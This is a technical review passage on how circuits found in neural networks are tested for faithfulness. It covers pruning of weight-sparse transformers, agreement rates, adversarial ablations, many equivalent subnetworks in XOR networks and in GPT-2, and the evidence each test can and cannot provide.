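Arora and colleagues' work on addition shows what such scores can detect. They gave a chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and calculated how much each neuron contributed to the output. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that contributed almost only when the sum ended in that digit. One neuron in layer 28, for example, contributed 3.67% on average when the sum ended in 2 and 0.00% otherwise. When a sum ending in 2 was paired at random with a sum ending in another digit, the neuron contributed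 more to the first in 99.8% of cases. They note that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified the same kinds of neuron in 2025, and that their own aim was to show that these neurons contribute to the answer.

Removing a neuron that contributes less than 4% may not change the answer, so the agreement rate could stay at 100% without it. The agreement rate is more useful for testing whether a circuit of such neurons produces the model's answers. In this experiment, Arora and colleagues compared the neurons with the last digit of the true sum, so the 99.8% doesn't measure agreement with Llama's answers.

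They did look at top answers in an experiment on state capitals, with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2 and tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. The probabilities show how much each change in the factor shifts the output, and the top answers show when the shift is large enough to change the answer. The same two measurements on the verb-number circuits would show how strongly the 200 neurons favor one verb and how often that verb is Llama's top answer.

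## Circuits pruned from weight-sparse transformers

The circuits discussed so far come from ordinary models, in which each neuron has thousands of connections and takes part in many tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers whose weights are nearly all zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do a given task. (This is a different group from the Gao and colleagues who studied hallucination neurons.) The circuits are small and easy to read, but a replication found that this kind of search can find circuits that produce the right answers through a computation the full model doesn't use.

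### Training and pruning

The models are small transformers in the style of GPT-2 that predict Python code. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ("dense") models of similar ability.

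Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, the researchers switched off as many "nodes" as possible by holding each at its average activation. Nodes include MLP neurons, channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes, only two of which are neurons. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, the other identifies its type, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string.

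The search gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

−average of log P_circuit(correct answer) + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the penalty for size. It then keeps just enough nodes to reach a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the correct answer. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance, so the nodes also matter to the full model.

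This formula uses the correct answer rather than the full model's answer. Suppose the full model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong answer 0.7. A circuit that copied the model exactly would have a loss of −log 0.3, or 1.20, while one that gave the correct answer 0.9 would have a loss of only 0.11. If the search instead minimised the KL divergence from the model's probabilities, the exact copy would score 0 and the other circuit 1.03. The pruning objective therefore favours circuits that correct the model's mistakes. On tasks the model almost always gets right, the two objectives favour nearly the same answers, so the difference is easy to miss.

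Gao and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to each circuit's final scores because the pruned circuits were often badly calibrated. They were unsure whether this was justified in general. Like a readout's threshold, the shift can change the circuit's answers, so a report of agreement would need to give the rate both before and after the shift.

### A task the model never learned

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Drori (2026) replicated the method with two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori replaced ablated activations with zeros instead of averages because zeros usually gave smaller circuits.

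One task was to continue prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the targets to nonsense, so that the circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The model's weights stayed the same, so pruning could only change which nodes remained in the circuit.

About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05. Drori describes this as accuracy above 95%, though strictly it means an average probability above 95% on the target word. A model trained on ordinary stories would very rarely continue the sentences this way, so the circuit's predictions must differ from the model's on almost every prompt. High accuracy after pruning therefore doesn't show that the full model does the task.

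The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found this difference somewhat reassuring, but still considered 30 nodes very few. The nonsense task is a useful baseline because it shows how large a circuit has to be before the search can make it produce an arbitrary answer. If a real task needed 30 nodes in this model, finding a circuit by pruning would mean little.

The control could be stricter. The nonsense targets still depend on whether the name is male or female, which the model already represents, so the search may have only needed to redirect that signal to different words. Assigning "is" and "when" to individual names at random would remove this shortcut. Durrani and colleagues used a similar control when they trained classifiers on arbitrary word labels.

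### The same answers from a different computation

Even on the real pronoun task, one of Drori's circuits worked differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head at the end of the prompt attended strongly to the name. The circuit kept none of the nodes that control where this head attends, so the head gave every word equal weight. The head still retrieved the name's gender because the nodes the circuit kept for carrying information were strongly active on names and nearly inactive on other words.

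For example, suppose a retained node has an activation of 6 on the name and 0 on the five other words. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the name retrieves 5.4. A head that averages all six words retrieves 1, which is weaker but still favors the right pronoun. The two mechanisms could give different answers on a prompt with two names, because equal attention would mix the names' genders. An agreement rate measured on prompts with one name would not distinguish them.

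Some nodes also changed their roles after pruning. In a circuit for telling questions from statements, one MLP output node was active on questions and nearly inactive elsewhere. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. Another node was negative on female names in a pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. A researcher who looked only at the pruned circuits would give these nodes clear labels that are wrong for the full model.

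Comparing each retained node's activations in the two runs takes little compute and can reveal this problem even when the circuit and the model always give the same answer. Some change is inevitable because the retained nodes receive altered inputs. But if a node distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning, it can't explain how the full model distinguishes them.

### Agreement on a new kind of prompt

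Drori's generalisation test uses a simplified version of the name-prediction task. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so two different rules gave the right answer:

| Prompt | Match the first person's gender | Use the opposite of the second person's gender |
|---|---|---|
| leo …, mia urged | him | him |
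| rita …, alex hugged | her | her |
| leo …, alex urged | him | her |
| mia …, rita hugged | her | him |

The rules agree on every prompt of the kind used for pruning and disagree on every prompt with two people of the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts. The model therefore can't be relying only on the second rule, which always fails on same-gender prompts.

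Drori ran the pruning search 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had found only the second rule. Circuits that did equally well on the original prompts could therefore behave in opposite ways on new ones.

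Drori reports probabilities of the correct answer, not agreement rates, but a rough calculation shows what the rates would look like. If the full model's figures are treated as accuracies, a circuit that follows the second rule perfectly gives the following results:

| | Opposite genders | Same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Full model correct | 89% | 81% |
| Circuit correct | 100% | 0% |
| Agreement rate | 89% | 19% |

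On same-gender prompts, the circuit matches the model only when the model is wrong. An overall agreement rate could hide this, as it could with GPT-2's rare errors. If same-gender prompts made up 5% of a test set, the overall rate would be 85.5%, only 3.5 points lower than on opposite-gender prompts alone.

Testing on fresh prompts of the original kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two rules agree on all of them. Fresh prompts are still needed because a circuit selected and tested on the same inputs may agree with the model partly by luck. Suppose a model has 3,000 nodes and a researcher looks for 10 that match its answers on 40 two-choice prompts. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible sets of 10. A set that guessed at random would match all 40 answers with a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰, so about 10¹⁶ sets would match perfectly by chance. Real circuits don't guess independently, but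 a search over so many candidates can easily find one that matches a small sample by chance. Repeated searches add to the risk, and Gao and colleagues used 256 tuning attempts for each combination of model and task.

Gao and colleagues' own evidence includes a successful prediction about new inputs. In one task, the model has to close either a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text to estimate the depth of nesting. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake as the depth signal weakened. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment.

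The circuit helped the researchers predict the full model's errors on inputs they had not used to find it, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss. However, they chose the circuit partly because it looked simple, and removed some redundant parts by hand.

### An earlier warning from simplified models

The difference between familiar and new inputs also appears when models are simplified by methods other than pruning. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how often simplified transformers made the same prediction as the originals. They kept all the neurons but simplified the vectors that determine where an attention head attends, for example by reducing them to a few dimensions.

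Friedman and colleagues' first models learned to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified a model by keeping only the four dimensions that varied most on 1,000 training sentences. On new sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the simplified version agreed with the original almost 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, it often gave different answers, although the original was still nearly perfect. The four dimensions apparently left out finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar patterns.

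Another simplification made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original well except on more deeply nested brackets, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified model can therefore generalise either better or worse than the model it is supposed to explain, and in both cases it mispredicts what the original will do.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. The worst case came from simplifying an attention head that helps copy words from earlier in the code, after which agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But they found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so a change in the inputs doesn't always reduce agreement.

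### How a search can manufacture a match

Gao and colleagues recognise that replacing activations with their averages is not a perfect test of faithfulness. They argue that putting a model into an unusual state should still harm its performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but the pruning search compares a huge number of possible ablations and keeps one that works, so even rare helpful effects can determine the result.

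Normalisation layers provide one such effect. These layers divide a vector by its overall size, which keeps activations in a stable range. Let s be the part of the final vector that points towards the correct answer and o the size of everything else. After normalisation, the signal for the correct answer is proportional to

s / √(s² + o²)

Suppose s is 3 and o is 30 in the full model, so the normalised signal is about 0.10. If a circuit reduces s to 0.5 and o to 1, its normalised signal is about 0.45. The circuit favours the answer more strongly than the full model does, even though it keeps only a sixth of the signal supporting that answer.

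Drori found that the vector entering the last normalisation layer was smaller in pruned models. To remove the advantage, Drori recorded the divisors from the full model's run and reused them in the circuit. In the example, the circuit's signal would fall to 0.5/30.1, or about 0.017. Freezing the divisors made the circuits much larger at a given loss, which suggests that amplification had made the original circuits look more complete than they were.

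Freezing normalisation improved generalisation to same-gender prompts for circuits from the model with 3,072 residual channels, but worsened it for circuits from a smaller model with 1,024 channels. Drori had tuned the search settings separately for each model, and one lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs. Freezing still seems the fairer test, since it stops the circuit from changing the size of its own signal, but it doesn't guarantee that the search finds the right mechanism.

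A match can also come from removing parts whose effects cancel. A comment on Drori's post describes this problem in large networks, where a search can delete important nodes as long as their combined effect gives the required answer. In the following invented example, the retained nodes add 2 to the score difference between "yes" and "no", and nodes A and B lie outside the circuit. A positive total gives "yes" and a negative total gives "no".

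| Nodes removed | Prompt used for selection (A adds 5, B subtracts 5) | New kind of prompt (A adds 1, B subtracts 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 2, "yes" | −2, "no" |
| A and B (the circuit) | 2, "yes" | 2, "yes" |
| A only | −3, "no" | −3, "no" |
| B only | 7, "yes" | 3, "yes" |

On the selection prompt, the large effects of A and B cancel, so the circuit reproduces both the model's answer and its exact score. On the new prompt they don't cancel, and the circuit gives the wrong prediction. Removing A alone would have exposed the problem without any new prompts.

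### Working circuits in random networks

Pruning can even make an untrained network perform well. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) removed some of the connections from image classifiers with random weights. When they chose the connections well, a network could recognise handwritten digits far more often than the 10% expected from guessing. Removing connections at random gave no improvement.

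*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) improved the search and applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The method gives each connection a score, keeps the highest-scoring connections in each layer and uses training examples to adjust the scores but never the weights. In one random network, it found a subnetwork with 20.6 million connections that classified 73.3% of images correctly, the same accuracy as a conventionally trained network with 21.8 million weights. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar result for translation, where a subnetwork that used trained word representations reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

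The number of candidates again explains this. If q is the chance that any one subnetwork works well and S is the number of subnetworks, the chance that none of them works is roughly (1 − q)^S. However small q is, this becomes negligible when S is large enough. In smaller image experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best results when they kept 30% to 70% of the connections, the range with the most possible combinations. Widening the network while keeping the subnetwork the same size also helped, because the search had more connections to choose from.

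In these experiments, choosing which connections to keep replaces training. Measuring agreement would reveal this, because the complete random network only guesses. On ImageNet, it would match its 73.3%-accurate subnetwork on about 0.1% of images. The harder case is a search that targets a trained model's answers, since a flexible enough search could reproduce those answers from almost any network.

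A suitable control would be to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights, still using the trained model's answers as the target. If this produced an equally small circuit with the same agreement rate, the agreement would be little evidence of what the trained weights do. The random subnetworks on ImageNet kept millions of connections, while the string-closing circuit has nine, so the older results show that a search can create a capability the network lacks, but not that it could do so with nine connections.

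### Testing a circuit against hostile ablations

If a circuit works only when the search removes everything else at once, one remedy is to vary what gets removed. The researcher keeps the circuit intact and restores random amounts of the other nodes, or lets an opposing search choose the amounts that do the most damage. If the other nodes really don't matter, the answers should stay the same. Applied to agreement, the strictest version would report the worst rate over all permitted ablations z:

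worst-case agreement = minimum over z of (1/n) Σ 1[r_z(xᵢ) = m(xᵢ)]

Here r_z(x) is the circuit's answer when z sets how much of each node outside the circuit remains. In the table above, an adversary could change the answer on the selection prompt by restoring B without A.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a four-layer language model. Instead of neurons, they used simple pieces of weight matrices that add up to the original weights. In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They pruned the model for this one prediction twice, once without an adversary and once with random and adversarial ablations during the search.

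| Condition | Probability of "her", 6 parts pruned without an adversary | Probability of "her", 150 parts pruned with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Only the retained parts | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other parts partly restored at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other parts restored by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

In the ordinary test, the six parts give the same top answer as the full model, and also when "lady" replaces "princess". An agreement rate would count both prompts as successes. Random ablation exposes no weakness either, but the adversary reduces the probability of "her" to almost zero. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small circuit can promote the right word but leaves out the parts that suppress competing predictions. They expect the same problem in much of the research that finds subnetworks by masking.

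The 150-part circuit is more robust but far harder to understand, and an attack still lowers its probability. It is also unclear how much robustness to require. An adversary with enough freedom can combine the small, random effects of unused parts until they overwhelm a circuit that most researchers would accept. When Bushnaq and colleagues attacked their decomposition of the whole model, the KL divergence from the model's normal output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320.

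They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations researchers would realistically perform. Another partial safeguard, described in the comments on Drori's post, is to make the adversary choose one ablation for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit accidental effects on each input separately. Anyone reporting a worst-case agreement rate would therefore need to state which ablations the adversary could use and how long it searched.

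### Matching the model's outputs

A simpler change is to prune towards the full model's probabilities instead of the correct answers. Correcting the model would then no longer improve a circuit's score, and pruning couldn't be aimed at a nonsense task, because the targets would come from the model. Bushnaq and colleagues used this kind of target when they divided up the whole model, but for the "princess" circuits they used the correct word. That choice helps explain why even the 150-part circuit raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000.

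Matching outputs wouldn't solve the generalisation problem by itself. On opposite-gender prompts, a circuit that uses the wrong pronoun rule can give nearly all the same answers as the full model, so the search would be unlikely to reject it. Adding same-gender prompts would separate the two rules, but someone would have to think of both rules first to know that those prompts were needed.

Drori expected less trouble from attribution graphs, which trace how one internal feature influences another, because researchers don't usually prune them directly for correct answers. Many of these graphs use cross-layer transcoders, replacement networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested them on a small logical model with a known mechanism. The transcoders could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step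 calculations that gave the same outputs. Explanations can therefore be unfaithful even when researchers don't prune them for correct answers.

Drori blames these problems on the pruning method, and they don't count against sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports that distinction. It examines single weights in sparse models from Drori and from Gao and colleagues, and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, unlike the weights in dense models.

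The claim that sparse models have smaller circuits is less secure, because it depends on pruning. Drori proposes to find a better measure of faithfulness, change the circuit search to satisfy it, and compare circuit sizes again. One candidate measure was the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that a circuit contains. A node's importance is how much the loss rises when only that node is removed. Every circuit Drori checked scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost every input, and Drori suspects that they only keep the model's activations in their usual range, so a low score may not mean that a circuit leaves out part of how the model does the task.

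## Small XOR networks in which many subnetworks agree with the whole

Drori's pruning runs found circuits that matched on familiar prompts but gave opposite answers on new ones. Nobody can list every circuit that gives the right answers in a language model, so it is hard to know how many a search has missed. In a very small network, researchers can test every circuit. The LessWrong series "Which Circuit is it?" (2026), by the user unruly abstractions and collaborators, does this for networks that compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

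### Two ways to compute the same answers

An invented network shows how different subnetworks can match the same whole. Its inputs are x and y, and it has four hidden neurons, each of which outputs 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

| Neuron | Condition |
|---|---|
| OR | x + y is above 0.5 |
| AND | x + y is above 1.5 |
| LEFT | x − y is above 0.5 |
| RIGHT | y − x is above 0.5 |

The network's score is OR − AND + LEFT + RIGHT, and it outputs 1 when the score is above 0.5. One subnetwork keeps only OR and AND, and its rule is "at least one input is on, but not both". A second subnetwork, which shares no neurons with the first, keeps only LEFT and RIGHT, and its rule is "one input is larger than the other".

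| Input (x, y) | Full network: score, answer | OR and AND only | LEFT and RIGHT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, answer 0 | 0, answer 0 | 0, answer 0 |
| (0, 1) | 2, answer 1 | 1, answer 1 | 1, answer 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2, answer 1 | 1, answer 1 | 1, answer 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, answer 0 | 0, answer 0 | 0, answer 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1, answer 1 | 1, answer 1 | 0, answer 0 |
| (0, 10) | 1, answer 1 | 0, answer 0 | 1, answer 1 |

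On the four binary inputs, both subnetworks agree with the full network and have identical scores. In the last two rows, only OR and AND match the full network at (0.4, 0.4), and only LEFT and RIGHT match it at (0, 10). Neither pair is the network's "real" method, because the full network adds the two together.

The example also shows that a neuron can be necessary when all the others are present, yet missing from a set that is sufficient by itself. Deleting only AND makes the full network output 1 instead of 0 on (1, 1), because nothing cancels OR any more. But LEFT and RIGHT by themselves give the right output on all four inputs.

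### Listing every subnetwork

The trained network in the series has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output. It answers 1 when its output score is above zero. A network of this shape has ten connections, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to keep or delete them. Its answers to the four input combinations can form only 2⁴ = 16 patterns, so an average of 64 subnetworks share each pattern. Many subnetworks probably do something trivial, such as always answering 0, but with so few input combinations, some can be expected to match the full network by coincidence.

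In the second post, *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, the researchers ran each subnetwork by itself. Several choices of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these were not contained in one another. Even with the neurons fixed, several patterns of connections worked. Preferring the smallest subnetwork didn't identify a single one, since two tied for the fewest connections but arranged them differently. For the later tests, they compared only the version of each choice of neurons that had the most connections.

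The post labels the two best candidates #34 and #44. These numbers are oddly high, because the network it describes has two layers of two neurons, which allow only nine subnetworks with at least one neuron in each layer. Three neurons per layer would allow 49, so the network in these comparisons may have been wider than the post states.

### Attempts to break the tie

The first comparison used the raw scores, which contain information that the answers omit. But the full network doesn't reproduce the ideal scores exactly either, and comparing scores at only four points provides little evidence.

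When random noise was added to the inputs, every subnetwork disagreed with the full network on some of them. At (0, 0), the scores of subnetwork #44 seemed to follow the full network's more closely than those of #34, yet #34 had the higher agreement rate. Which subnetwork looked better depended on whether the comparison used scores or the number of matching answers.

Next they tried inputs far outside the training inputs, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), where the right answer is still 1. These inputs didn't clearly separate #34 from #44 either.

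The network in these tests had been trained on inputs with added noise of standard deviation 0.2. The researchers trained another with almost no noise (0.001) and repeated the comparison. This time the subnetworks differed much more, but their ranking depended on the test. Subnetwork #44 was more robust to noise than #47, while #47 did better far from the training inputs. Some subnetworks also gave more correct answers than the full network on noisy inputs, which counts against them as faithful copies of it.

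Training noise has this effect because it exposes the network to more of the input space. Without noise, training determines the outputs at only four points, so the full network and its subnetworks can have very different boundaries between 0 and 1 elsewhere. With noise, the full network and the best subnetworks came close to the ideal boundary. The researchers tentatively conclude that tests based on outputs are more reliable when the full network is closer to the ideal rule.

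Agreement helps predict what the full network will do on new inputs. It is less helpful for choosing between subnetworks, because any two that approximate XOR well will agree, just as two accurate but unrelated classifiers do. Training with noise makes agreement more common and therefore weaker evidence about which neurons the network relies on.

### How quickly the alternatives multiply

The series builds on a result from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked whether the usual tests of a circuit are strict enough to leave only one explanation, a property they call identifiability. Their "circuit error" is one minus the agreement rate, so a perfect circuit agrees with the full network on every input.

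An XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 perfect circuits. On average, there were about 536 ways to label the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted their activations. Agreement with the full model therefore did not determine which neurons compute XOR or what each of them computes.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are too low because the search skipped the larger circuits. Adding noise during training reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of labellings.

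They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, which are three neurons wide, contained 3,209 circuits that worked on the training images. Each of these becomes a circuit for the whole classifier when all the earlier layers are kept. The ambiguity therefore isn't limited to toy tasks, although this count comes from a very narrow part of the network.

However, when a network of fixed size had to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell, at least up to four gates. Language models do many things at once, so we can't simply extrapolate the counts from XOR networks to them.

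### Two name-prediction circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, including for the name-prediction task. They ran an automated search for connections, then repeated it with an extra penalty:

loss = task error + size penalty + completeness penalty + λ × (reuse of connections from the earlier circuit)

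A larger λ pushes the search harder towards connections it has not used before. The connections outside a circuit contribute zero.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Right name preferred | 100% | 100% |
| Right name preferred by the rest of the model after removing the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections found in either. Chen and colleagues score circuits by whether they give the right name, not by whether they match the model's answer. But the intact model also scored 100% in their experiments, so if the test prompts were the same, both circuits agreed with it every time. Because the model made no errors in the test, that agreement can't show whether either circuit would reproduce the model's mistakes.

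Their explanation is that a model's output is roughly a sum of many small contributions, and different subsets can have nearly the same total. For example, 4 and 1 add up to 5, and so do 3 and 2. The number of subsets grows much faster than the number of connections, so near-matches become common. When the model favors one of the two names by a comfortable margin, the remaining differences don't change which name it picks. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this under the assumption that the model is close to linear around the inputs being studied.

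There is good evidence that GPT-2 contains many different circuits, but weaker evidence that they have nothing important in common. Circuits A and B share 96 connections, which is low but about twice the 46 expected for two random circuits of these sizes. Removing A leaves 93% of B in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Either the shared connections matter a great deal or the rest of the model interferes with B, and either way B is not an independent backup for A.

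Over 20 runs of the search with the penalty, the circuits averaged 929 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues present this shrinking overlap as evidence against a common core. But random selection would be expected to leave essentially no connections common to all 20 runs, and those 11 achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves. A chain of three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7%.

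Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model needs those three connections:

| Removed from the full model | Right name preferred |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing the connections one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, but removing two at once makes the model prefer the wrong name most of the time. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it no longer found a circuit with accuracy above 80% on the whole task. When they split the prompts by which name comes first, the search found good circuits without those connections. The three connections therefore seem nearly necessary for a small circuit that handles both orders, but not for one that handles only one order.

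### Flipping an answer with twelve neurons

Chen and colleagues worked with connections between large components. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a related question about single MLP neurons. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a large Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

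Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the end of the prompt with those from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer "flips" if the model then gives Simba a higher score than Scar. Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

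| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Of those, flipped by two subsets with no neuron in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

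Changing Yavuz's subsets of neurons flipped the model's answer while the rest of the model kept running, but the study doesn't show that any subset could produce "Scar" or "Simba" without the rest of the model. To check that, a researcher would need an agreement test, which means keeping only the subset, ablating the other neurons and checking whether the answer stays the same.

Disjoint subsets can each flip an answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose that changing each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin between Scar and Simba by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so the 12 contain four disjoint groups that each do so. If the model is more confident and the margin is 6.5, a flip takes seven of the same neurons, and 12 neurons can't contain two disjoint groups of seven.

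Yavuz's data fit this account. The effects of single neurons were nearly additive, and disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the comparison exploratory. Even so, it supports reporting the margin with any claim that a group of neurons is, or isn't, the only one that can change an answer.

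Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, where they made chat models refuse harmful requests by zeroing rows of weights. They found that two selection methods both worked but chose largely different rows, so they claim that the rows are sufficient but not necessary or unique.

### Different connections, same computation?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that two circuits can have different connections but compute the same thing. It studied five Pythia language models on a copying task, in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The task had five conditions: four drew words from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to common, and the fifth was mixed. The researchers ran the circuit search three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

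The circuits varied a lot. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs for the same frequency band. Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, which might suggest the model processes rare and common words differently.

The researchers tested this by using each circuit on the other bands. In the largest model, they started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. Accuracy rose by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 on the others, so the added connections helped almost as much on the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99% of the gap between the connections common to all five and a full circuit.

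They also swapped the model's internal state on a prompt from one band with its state on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt whose state was swapped in at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that these tests can detect more than one mechanism, the researchers trained small models to follow either of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked interchangeably, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

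The transfer and swapping experiments support a common mechanism, but the rate of agreement between circuits adds almost no further evidence. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 78% to 93% of the time. The circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model, and independent errors at those levels would give agreement of about 79% to 92%.

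*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes three possible reasons for the variety: an unstable search, several small circuits that work equally well, and several independent pathways in the model itself. Its results directly support the first two. They are compatible with the third but don't establish it, and the same caution applies to circuits A and B in GPT-2.

### How the search adds to the variety

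Some of the variety comes from choices the researcher makes. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the least similar pair of name-prediction circuits from one pruning method had an overlap of 0.06 when the search rewarded the right name, and 0.34 when it rewarded matching the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Many more circuits can get a two-way choice right than can reproduce a full set of probabilities. Chen and colleagues also got different circuits from another method, ACDC, by changing only the order in which it processed the attention heads.

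Whether a circuit passes also depends on the scoring rule. Some studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised the common core's accuracy by 22 to 85 points, depending on the model. This lenient rule lets more circuits pass and hides the differences between them.

Wu and colleagues traced part of the instability to how searches estimate a connection's importance. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope along the path from one prompt to another by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 10 in the first half of the path, where the slope is 1, and stays at 10 in the second half, where the slope is 0. The average slope is 0.5, so the estimate is 5, although the activation raised the output by 10. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at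 each step by the change at that step, which gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. On new prompts sampled from the same template, their method's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

The differences between sentence templates remained even with a better estimate. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses different circuits for different templates. They may be right, but the copying experiments show that low overlap alone isn't enough to establish this. Running each template's circuit on the other templates would be a more direct test.

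### Evidence beyond agreement

Full agreement shows that a retained set of neurons is sufficient under the inputs, replacement values and rule for choosing an answer used in the test. It doesn't show that the set is the only sufficient one, that the model needs it, or that the full model computes the answer in the same way. Testing each of these claims requires a different intervention.

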